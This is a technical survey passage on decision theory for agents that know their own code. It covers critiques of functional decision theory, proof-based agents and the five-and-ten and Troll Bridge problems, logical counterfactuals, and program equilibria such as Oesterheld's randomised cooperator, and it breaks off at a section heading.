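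Demski also thought that a nationality predictor could depend slightly on the choice. Suppose the agent is a Scot who two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If we imagine this agent one-boxing, perhaps we should imagine the other readers one-boxing too. That would change the statistics for Scots, though probably not enough to change the prediction.

MacAskill next objects that a tiny change in the predictor can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to one-box and also, through some blind physical process, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose someone examines the gene, concludes that its bearer will one-box, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters will want to one-box here, because someone is making a prediction. But there are cases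 in between, such as an examiner who barely understands the procedure, and the advice would have to switch somewhere among them.

One commenter answered that FDT two-boxes in both cases, since an agent's decision doesn't affect its genes or what an examiner finds in them. This seems right, but MacAskill can still describe a long series of predictors ranging from a gene test to a full simulation.

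Other commenters said that any theory that recommends the best option will have sharp switches. For example, a traveller choosing between two hotels changes the booking as soon as the other hotel becomes slightly cheaper. The comparison is only partly apt, because the hotels are about equally good when the traveller switches. But if sameness is all or nothing, a tiny change in the predictor can turn one-boxing from a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $999,000.

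Weighting by p removes this jump. If p rises gradually along the series, so does the expected gain from one-boxing, and the advice changes at p = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. But p is supposed to be the probability that the predictor's computation matches the agent's, and MacAskill denies any objective fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm.

### The two calculators

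He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same sum in different notation. The foreign calculator's physical process is the same on either reading.

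MacAskill argues that even if a predictor simulates the agent, whether it runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret its symbols, so functional decision theory (FDT) would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states, and many systems have many such mappings. If some process in the US economy happened to map onto the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent that imagined choosing differently would also have to imagine a different economy.

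Philosophers of mind had argued about such mappings decades earlier. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple machine with a limited number of internal states). Suppose an automaton without inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor.

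David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. The rock implements the automaton only if it would also have gone through the right states after starting in a different one. He found that a device with a clock and a dial could still meet this condition for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required a system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and interact in the same way.

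Chalmers's conditions make accidental matches much rarer. For the economy to run the agent's algorithm, it would have to respond correctly to every input the agent might receive, not just match it once. But the conditions don't rule out either reading of the foreign calculator, because it works for every sum under both.

### Replies to MacAskill

Demski accepted that indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT. He suggested treating judgments about what would follow from a different output as subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities, though he granted that adding another source of indeterminacy is a drawback. He also thinks there are other reasons we need facts about which computations are running, since he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on its computations. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that minds are computations.

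Others replied that an agent facing the calculators doesn't need to choose between the readings. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* treats two functions f and g as equivalent if a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)).

For the calculators, φ leaves each sum unchanged and flips the sign of the answer. A commenter on MacAskill's essay made the same point with a simulation that answers in French. The agent only has to compare the case where it outputs "one-box" and the simulation outputs "une boîte" with the case where it outputs "two-box" and the simulation outputs "deux boîtes".

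The labels on the outputs don't matter, as a small change to Nesov's program shows. Suppose reverse() returns "two-box" whenever agent() returns "one-box", and vice versa. The predictor now runs reverse() and fills the opaque box if the output is "two-box". Its forecasts are as accurate as before, and the agent can still deduce that the box will be full if it one-boxes. The outputs of agent() and reverse() always differ, but each determines the other.

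A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* applied this kind of reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma. One twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. If the first twin swaps "red" and "blue" throughout a record of its own reasoning, the result is a valid record for an agent in the other room. Translating the program into the other language doesn't change its behaviour. The first twin can therefore prove that if it cooperates, the other does too, without deciding whether their algorithms are "really" the same.

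Relabelling alone, however, would count too many computations as the same decision. On a single input, the agent and the nationality predictor have one output each, so some relabelling will always match them. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* therefore requires an equivalence that the agent can construct, check and benefit from. For identical code on two machines, the agent checks for hardware faults and differences in timing. If it can't read the other program, it tries many inputs to look for one on which the two programs give different outputs. It tests a supposed predictor with randomised trials, which would reveal whether the predictor merely reads a gene. If the agent finds no equivalence worth using, it follows CDT. The post accepts that agents with different abilities to find equivalences will make different decisions.

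These tests can distinguish a simulation from a nationality predictor by showing whether predictions change when the tester changes the agent's code. But a causal theorist can accept every test result and still hold the prediction fixed, because no test makes the agent's actual code return a different output.

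## Reasoning about what one's own code will not do

An agent that can read its own source code has to compare its options even though the code allows only one of them. An agent whose code returns "one-box" still has to work out what two-boxing would earn. Running its own code to find out would start the same endless loop that Dai's agent had to avoid, so Vladimir Slepnev's agent proves theorems about its code instead.

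### Choosing by proof

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has the text of two deterministic programs, agent() and world(). It works in two steps:

1. Search for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", for different acts a and payoffs u.
2. Take the largest u found and return the a that goes with it.

The proofs are written in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer can check every step. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough for proofs about programs, since numbers can encode programs and their runs. In PA, "if P, then Q" is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

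In Newcomb's problem, the agent proves that if agent() = "one-box", then world() = $1,000,000, and that if agent() = "two-box", then world() = $1,000. Both proofs are short and use only the text of world(). The agent compares the payoffs and one-boxes.

One of the two theorems has a false premise, because agent() never returns "two-box". Slepnev explains that this does no harm because the agent acts on the theorem with the highest payoff. Doing so makes that theorem's premise true, so the agent gets the payoff in the theorem.

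If PA is consistent, it can prove only one payoff for each act, even an act the agent doesn't take. A reader of the post explained why. Suppose PA proved that two-boxing pays $1,000 and also that it pays $2,000. Two-boxing would then imply a contradiction, and therefore anything at all, including a payoff of a billion dollars. An agent that searched long enough would find this theorem and take both boxes. But PA would then have proved something false about a run that anyone can trace step by step, so PA would be inconsistent. As Nesov put it, the acts that the agent doesn't take look like consistent possible worlds, even though they aren't.

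The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So the agent doesn't know what it will choose, even though it knows its own code perfectly.

Slepnev's argument guarantees the payoff of the chosen act, but not that the agent assigns sensible payoffs to the acts it rejects. Another reader showed this with an agent that consults a module for probabilities instead of looking for proofs. Suppose world() returns 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. The module gives 99% probability to "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes act 2, it gets 5", so the agent chooses act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take act 1. Slepnev replied that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same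 time". Checking its forecasts against the facts would not reveal the problem.

### Five dollars or ten

Proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note.

```
Notes:     if agent() is "ten":  return 10
           otherwise:            return 5
```

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a larger payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one in the time allowed, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail.

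Let P be the statement "if agent() = 'five', then world() = 5, and if agent() = 'ten', then world() = 0". If the agent takes the $5, P is true, because its first half describes what happens and its second half has a false antecedent. The agent, in turn, takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P. This reasoning is circular, and circular reasoning does not normally prove anything.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, turns it into one. Write □P for "PA can prove P". The theorem is:

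If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA can prove □P → P ("if PA can prove P, then P") only for statements P that it can prove anyway. One might expect it to prove this for every P, since the statement seems to say only that PA's proofs are reliable. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which applies the theorem to programs that cooperate, outlines the proof in words. The proof assumes that PA proves □P → P and uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if PA can prove Ψ, then P".

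1. Suppose PA can prove Ψ. Then PA can also prove that it can prove Ψ, since it can check its own proofs.
2. Combining the two gives P, so PA can prove P.
3. By the assumption, P follows. PA has therefore shown that if it can prove Ψ, then P.
4. But that is Ψ. So PA has proved Ψ, can prove that it has done so, and from the two proves P.

For the two notes, the following argument can be formalized in PA using the text of the programs. If PA proves P, the agent's search will find a proof, the agent will take the $5, and P will be true for the reasons above. PA therefore proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. Because the agent's search has a length limit, the full argument needs a bounded version of the theorem and a large enough limit.

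Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* sets it out in six lines. Every line is valid, so the agent won't find a mistake by thinking further. An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then P(ten) = 0, and its expected payoff given "ten" is 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly. Their agent takes the $10 by default, so a proof can only make it switch to the $5. Slepnev's agent does better on this problem because the genuine proof that "ten" pays $10 is very short, and the agent acts on the highest payoff it finds. A proof that it won't take the $10 would even help, since the agent could then also prove that "ten" pays a million dollars.

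The danger returns when the agent stops before finding the honest proof. Benja Fallenstein first raised this worry, and Slepnev formalised it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and acts on it if it is valid. Q looks only for a proof that taking the $5 is best. By the same Löbian reasoning such a proof exists, so Q finds it and the agent takes the $5. A comment in *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher* attributes the problem to Q's refusal to accept natural proofs. An ordinary search accepts any proof, but Q ignores the honest ones, which is enough to make the spurious proof's conclusion true.

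A proof search can also go wrong by accident. Suppose someone adds a long calculation just before the line that returns 10. The genuine proof has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the program never reaches it. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the branch with the calculation paid $0 instead of $10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

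### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

Nesov suggested a remedy in 2011: if an act implies an absurdity, perform it immediately. Slepnev built an agent around this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. Suppose a program goes through all the proofs in PA and halts when it finds a proof of P. Asking the oracle about this program reveals whether P has a proof of any length. The agent works as follows:

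1. If PA proves that agent() ≠ a for some act a, return a.
2. For each act a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved that "ten" pays $0. PA also proves from the text of world() that "ten" pays $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA proves that agent() ≠ "ten". The first step then makes the agent take the $10, so PA has proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So the only provable payoffs are $5 for "five" and $10 for "ten", and the agent takes the $10. The same argument shows that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

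As long as PA is sound, the agent never acts on the first step. The step still prevents PA from proving what the agent will do, so PA never proves a conditional merely because its antecedent is false. Slepnev also gets a clear definition of the best act as the one PA proves to be best.

The obvious drawback is that the agent needs a halting oracle, which no computer has. A real agent has to limit its search, and Slepnev complained about his first agent that nothing in the world program determines the right limit. The new agent also gives up if PA proves no payoff for some act, which Slepnev said often happens in games between unlike players. He had no good account of such "unfair" problems, including the case where the agent has more computing power than its predictor.

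Nesov at first thought that the rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it gives a consistent theory of what would follow from each act. He soon found this less interesting, because one could get much the same result by replacing the agent, wherever it occurs in the world, with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed in PA. But anyone who can find all those places has already worked out how the world depends on the agent.

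A problem called Troll Bridge turns the rule against the agent. Crossing a bridge is worth 10, waiting is worth 0, and a troll destroys the bridge under anyone who crosses because of the chicken rule. One version is:

```
Bridge:    if agent() is "wait":                  return 0
           if PA proves agent() is not "cross":   return -10
           otherwise:                             return 10
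```

Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose PA can prove P. Waiting provably yields 0, so the agent won't cross on the basis of P. It could cross only if PA also proved a better payoff for crossing, or proved directly that the agent doesn't cross. Proofs of two different payoffs for crossing would also imply that it doesn't cross, so in either case the troll destroys the bridge and P is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent therefore waits and gets 0, although a program that simply crossed would get 10. Taylor agrees that this is a problem for agents that play chicken.

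### Uncertainty and experiments

Real agents are never certain what they will do, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty is enough to avoid these difficulties. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious proof in the case where it does. A small chance of a hardware fault does not lead to sensible expectations either. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to come with all the other consequences of damaged circuits. Going left for that reason is a mistake, even if left happens to be better.

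An agent can instead occasionally choose an act at random and learn from the result. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter used for a small probability. If the agent plays the five-and-ten problem often enough, it will learn what the $10 note is worth, provided that it can't tell when it is about to explore.

An act done at random may have different results from the same act done as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent might conclude from this experiment that stealing is worthwhile. If the agent's code made it steal regularly, the interviewer would not hire it.

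In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the prediction and the choice use the same random number. Suppose the agent normally two-boxes but one-boxes at random in one run out of a thousand. If the numbers are separate, the agent almost always finds an empty box when it one-boxes, and it learns that one-boxing pays nothing. If the number is shared, the predictor foresees the exception and fills the box, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Slepnev rejected a similar proposal because it requires the copies to share their randomness, which he thought unrealistic in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

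### What the robot could have done

In 2020 Taylor illustrated the difficulty with a robot looking back on a decision. The robot reads that its source code is A, considers acts X and Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. The robot still thinks it could have done Y, and Taylor asks what would have been true if it had.

The most literal answer is a logical counterfactual, in which A stays the same but returns Y. FDT relies on such counterfactuals when it intervenes on the output of a fixed function. Taylor objects that nobody has given a good account of them, and that reasoning about such a world eventually reaches a contradiction. A commenter replies that people keep their hypotheses separate from their beliefs, so the two don't conflict. Taylor answers that the conflict is within the hypothesis, because the imagined world includes the text of A, and anyone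 there who works through it gets X.

If the robot stops before it reaches the contradiction, it still has to decide how much else to change in the world it imagines. *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks this about an agent that follows logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, and is thinking of defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the imagined world, the only defectors might be the agent, its exact copies and detailed simulations of it, or every agent of its kind might defect in every similar dilemma. The change could even go back to *Homo erectus*, with our ancestors defecting on one another and dying out, so that there are no humans. The paper criticizes existing work on logical counterfactuals for covering only toy problems, where everything is either an exact simulation of the agent or completely different from it.

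Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and its options are open only in that sense. It can choose by comparing material conditionals, as Slepnev's agent does. Once it has had time to run A, it knows that it does X, and "if I do Y, then Q" is true for every Q, so these conditionals are useless for judging the choice afterward.

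Taylor saw a kind of relativism in this. An observer with a faster computer may know the robot's output before the robot does, so the two disagree about which acts are open to the robot and can't easily agree on whether it chose well. Nonrealism also doesn't prevent spurious proofs. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* draws a related distinction between external and reflective problems. Someone outside the problem can compare many possible agents and ask which decision earns the most. An agent that knows its own code and that it maximises utility has to ask which decision earns the most for a utility maximiser, which may rule out some agents the outsider could consider.

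Taylor's second alternative is policy-dependent source code. A robot that does Y after reading "your code is A" can't be running A, because A returns X. If what the robot reads is always accurate, it would have read something else, such as "your code is B." This imagined world is consistent, because B is an ordinary program that returns Y. But what the robot reads now depends on what it does later, so Taylor gives up the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier acts. She has the robot choose a whole policy, as in UDT.

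This account answers the question Schwarz's version of FDT left open, at least when the predictor examines the robot itself. If the robot had one-boxed, its code would have been B, and the predictor would have read B. The account also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that A takes the $5 implies nothing about what the $10 is worth, because a robot that takes the $10 isn't running A. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary.

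Taylor conceded to one commenter that nothing singles out B among the many programs that return Y. She said the choice often makes no difference, but accepted that it is a theoretical problem. Another commenter proposed A′, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This is similar to Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals, and Taylor accepted it as the version of her idea that changes the code as little as possible.

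### The robot and the lucky worlds

Demski objected to both alternatives in the discussion of Taylor's post. He thought material conditionals were a poor way to state nonrealism, and cited a case called the happy dance problem. An agent has an even chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment is as bad for it as losing $100. The agent thinks it is 80% likely to dance if it gets the money. Its initial probabilities are therefore 0.5 for no money, 0.4 for money and a dance, and 0.1 for money without a dance.

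Before it knows whether the money will come, the agent compares two policies by conditioning on material conditionals.

| Statement | Probability of the money, given the statement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| If I get the money, I dance | 0.4/0.9 ≈ 44% | $400 |
| If I get the money, I don't dance | 0.1/0.6 ≈ 17% | about $167 |

Dancing looks better to the agent, even though its only effect is to cost the agent $100. The second statement is true whenever the money doesn't come. Because the agent doubts that it would refrain from dancing, learning that the statement is true makes the money less likely. So expecting to dance gives the agent a reason to dance.

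Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already know that it has the money. Demski agreed that this works, but only for agents that update on what they see. He preferred conditional beliefs to material conditionals. If a conditional probability is basic, rather than a ratio of two other probabilities, it can have a value even when the agent is certain that it won't do the act. Demski claimed that an agent similar to EDT could then solve both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

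He was also unsympathetic to policy-dependent source code, because he thought it moves the contradictions elsewhere. If B replaces A while everything else stays the same, the code no longer fits the process by which programmers wrote it. Taylor accepted that the change would spread backwards in time. A robot that reads B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B and that something earlier led them to do so. The difference would eventually trace back to different initial conditions, random events, or even laws of physics.

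Demski thought that such distant worlds would be a bad guide to action. He described a robot that repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays $10, and right, which pays $5. After long experience, its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that produced a robot with the same experience but that goes right. That world might be very different from ours, and going right might well pay $100 there. The robot would then go right for a reward that the actual world doesn't offer.

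Demski strengthened the point with a series of robots that each have an exception in their code. The Nth robot goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If the worlds that produce such robots vary a great deal, and about one in ten is far better than the real world, then somewhere around N = 10 there will probably be an exceptional robot in one of the better worlds. Whenever the real robot has gone right on only a tenth of its turns, this exceptional robot would go right. Going left would prove that the real robot isn't the exceptional one, so it goes right. It can therefore never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, even though the problem should be easy to learn. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such a robot would reason.

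Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If the robot thinks that it maximises a utility function U, which rewards going left, and then considers going right, there are three possibilities: going right maximises U after all, the robot maximises some other function, or it doesn't maximise anything. A logical counterfactual requires the first, which Taylor found the hardest to imagine. She granted that the worlds in the other two cases might be odd in a problematic way, and that unusual decisions would be evidence about how the robot came to exist. This reminded her of the smoking lesion, and she expected policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski found the idea more plausible than he had at first, but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given.

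Taylor and Demski were partly answering different questions. Taylor looked for the most coherent explanation of how the robot might go right, while Demski wanted to know what going right would earn here, which the most coherent explanation may not answer. Using A′ without changing the surroundings would remove the appeal of the lucky worlds, but it would bring back the mismatch between the code and its history.

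They also disagreed about how much the robot should calculate before it chooses. Demski pointed out that an agent that sets aside its logical knowledge has no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which policy. Taylor wanted the agent to keep that knowledge and set aside only its observations. She has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought in 2020. In a comment quoted in *usd1000 usd prize circular dependency of counterfactuals*, she mentions a later attempt to reconcile free will with determinism using linear logic, in which reasoning from a premise uses it up.

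### Attempts since 2025

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) starts from two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle: "If Hobbes had succeeded, we would have been surprised" and "If Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured." The first sounds true and the second false, but on the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both are true, because nobody can square the circle. This view, called vacuism, doesn't help the robot any more than the material conditional did, since everything would follow from A returning Y.

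Huang and Wen evaluate conditionals with a selection function, which picks a set of worlds for each supposition. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in all of those worlds. They divide worlds into three layers. Worlds in the innermost layer are metaphysically possible. Those in the next layer break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic, so one can still reason that gold is a metal in a world where its atomic number is 50. In the outermost layer, logic may fail, and any sentence can be true or false independently of the others. A stronger version of the system requires the selection function always to pick at least one world, so a conditional is no longer automatically true when its supposition is impossible.

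The robot could place "A returns Y" in either of the impossible layers. In the layer where classical logic still holds, the text of A and the rules for running it imply that A returns X, so one of them has to change, and the result is close to Taylor's program B. In the outermost layer the text can stay the same, but none of the inferences the robot needs to work out what happens after Y are guaranteed to hold. The logic determines which inferences are valid, but it takes the selection function as given, so it does not determine which impossible world the robot should consult.

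*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes ordinary counterfactuals as notoriously difficult to interpret and proposes a common foundation for them using structural equation models, the kind of causal model on which the do-operator works. Replacing an equation avoids contradictions, but the robot still has to choose which equation to replace. Replacing the one for its act gives CDT's intervention, and replacing the one for its code gives something like A′.

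*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes another route. It regards logical counterfactuals as not yet well defined and replaces them with an agent's beliefs about its own policy. The agent predicts its own acts in the same way as everything else, and assigns a joint probability w(π, ν) to each pair of a policy π for itself and an environment ν. The "degree of functional similarity" of a pair is

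log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))].

The similarity between two moves is zero if the agent considers them independent and positive if it thinks they occur together more often than chance. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability 0.4 to both players cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity is log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.68 for a matching pair and about −1.32 for a mixed one. The agent then expects the other player to match its move 80% of the time, which is enough to make cooperating better with the payoffs used earlier. If all four cases had probability 0.25, defecting would be better.

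The paper proves that an agent that treats its policy and its environment as independent behaves like an ordinary agent, which regards itself as separate from the world. It also shows that the two are never independent under the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of assigning initial probabilities. This prior assigns higher probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world where two agents share code has a shorter description than one where they don't.

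The definition of similarity applies only to worlds where every act has some chance of occurring, so that the conditional probabilities are well defined. This avoids the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem, but the agent's expectations about acts it neglects can still be wrong. The paper proves that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the best response to its own beliefs, even when those beliefs give the true world some probability. For some priors, its predictions about what would happen if it departed from its usual policy can stay wrong indefinitely.

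## Running another agent's code

An agent has trouble working out what would follow from an act that its own code rules out. Another agent's code is easier to reason about, because the first agent can run it to see what it returns. This is difficult when the other agent may be trying to run the first one's code at the same time. Game theorists have studied this situation mostly through the Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs that can read and run each other.

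### Program games and the matching program

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the others' source code, can read its own, and returns a move. The players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to switch programs.

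The best-known example is the self-recognising program of McAfee and Howard, in the short form that Tennenholtz gave it.

```
Match:     if opponent's text = my text:  return "cooperate"
           otherwise:                     return "defect"
```

With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), two players who both submit Match get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's Match defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

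*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Players who submit programs to play for them can reach it without a new decision theory. They submit the programs before anything runs, and the text that one player submits is an ordinary cause of what the other's program reads. A player who follows CDT and expects to meet Match will therefore submit Match. The program itself decides very little. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan remarks that such programs don't compute expected utility at all.

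Tennenholtz extended the idea to games with any number of players and moves. The players agree on a strategy for each player, and all submit the same program, which contains these strategies and a list of punishments. If all the submitted texts match, each copy plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other copies play the strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as they can. This works for any payoffs the players can produce with independent strategies, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

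In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so unequal deals are stable too. In an example from the interview, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first has no reason to withdraw, because Match-style punishment would reduce its average to 1.

### One extra space

Suppose two players both intend to submit Match, but one types an extra space. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one player writes "if the texts are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who have talked beforehand can agree on an exact text, but people who write their programs separately are unlikely to write the same one.

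Comparing what the programs compute, instead of how they are written, would not fix this, because Match and the reworded version also behave differently, as Filan notes. Each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other.

Entrants in tournaments have used looser tests of the same kind. Filan took part in one where contestants wrote short JavaScript programs, many of which searched the opponent's code for a phrase that promised cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld, the computer scientist he interviews, recalls an earlier tournament in which programs looked for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

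### Two programs that run each other

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way to find out what the opponent will do is to run that code.

```
Mirror:    return opponent(Mirror)
```

Here opponent(Mirror) is the move that the opponent's program makes when it receives Mirror's code. Mirror cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. A player who knows that the other has submitted Mirror does best to submit a program that cooperates with it.

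But two copies of Mirror playing each other never finish. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so no run ever returns a move. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes this as a loop in "strategic time", where each player tries to see the other's move before making its own.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Mirror stops simulating after a million steps and makes a default move. When it plays a copy of itself, the simulated copy has the same limit, and simulating a million steps takes at least a million steps, so the outer program runs out of time first. Both real programs therefore make the default move. If the default is to defect, they get 1 each. If it is to cooperate, an opponent can waste a million steps and then defect, which earns it 5.

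### Cooperating outright now and then

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple fix. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies its move.

```
Grounded:  with probability e:  return "cooperate"
           otherwise:           return opponent(Grounded)
```

When Grounded meets itself, each run has a chance e of ending the chain. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so both players cooperate. The probability that the chain goes on forever is zero.

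The average length of the chain follows from a short equation. Let R be the expected number of runs. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − e it starts another run that is in the same position. So

R = 1 + (1 − e)R,

which gives R = 1/e. If e is 0.01, each player's program sets off a chain of 100 runs on average, counting its own.

Oesterheld compares Grounded to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real move to the last. The earlier rounds take place only inside the simulations, so only the last round produces payoffs. Oesterheld also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in this way.

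The table shows how Grounded does against several opponents when e is 0.1.

| Opponent | Opponent cooperates | Grounded cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Grounded's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, in any wording | always | always | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | always | always | 3 | 3 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 55% | 2.425 | 2.175 |
| Always defects | never | 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Match | never | 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

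Two versions of Grounded cooperate even if their code differs in spacing or in the value of e. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that Grounded also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents instead of running them. Match is the exception, because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

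### How generous the program can be

Grounded gives opponents a reason to cooperate only if e is small enough. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability p. Grounded then cooperates with probability

q = e + (1 − e)p.

The opponent's random choice in the simulation is independent of its choice in the real game. It therefore gets 3 with probability pq, 5 with probability (1 − p)q, and 1 with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Its expected payoff is

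3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Replacing q with its value gives

1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p².

As p increases, this expression rises more and more slowly and may eventually fall. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply exactly when the slope at p = 1 is not negative. That slope is 3 − 5e − 2(1 − e) = 1 − 3e, so the condition is e ≤ 1/3.

The limit on e must also account for opponents that defect only some of the time. When e is below 1/2, an opponent that always defects earns 1 + 4e, less than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. But at e = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times out of six earns about 3.02. Occasional defection can earn more because the simulation may show a cooperative move when the real move is a defection.

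The limit also depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, e can be as high as 2/3 because the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. The opponent's expected payoff is then 1 − p + 3q, which has no pq term, so mixing the two moves brings no extra gain.

These calculations assume that the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. An opponent that could would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, and Grounded would lose every time.

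A low e protects Grounded from defectors but requires more computation. Raising e from 0.01 to 1/3 shortens the average chain from 100 runs to 3, but it also raises the payoff of an opponent that always defects from 1.04 to about 2.33. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the program's weaknesses. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) reduces payoffs as computation time grows.

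The equilibrium can break down if running programs reduces payoffs. Suppose that each run in a program's chain takes 0.1% off its owner's payoff. Two copies of Grounded with e = 0.01 then get about 2.73 each instead of 3. A player who expects to meet Grounded could avoid nearly all of that loss by submitting a program that always cooperates. But the other player would then do better to submit one that always defects.

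### Why a third player breaks the scheme

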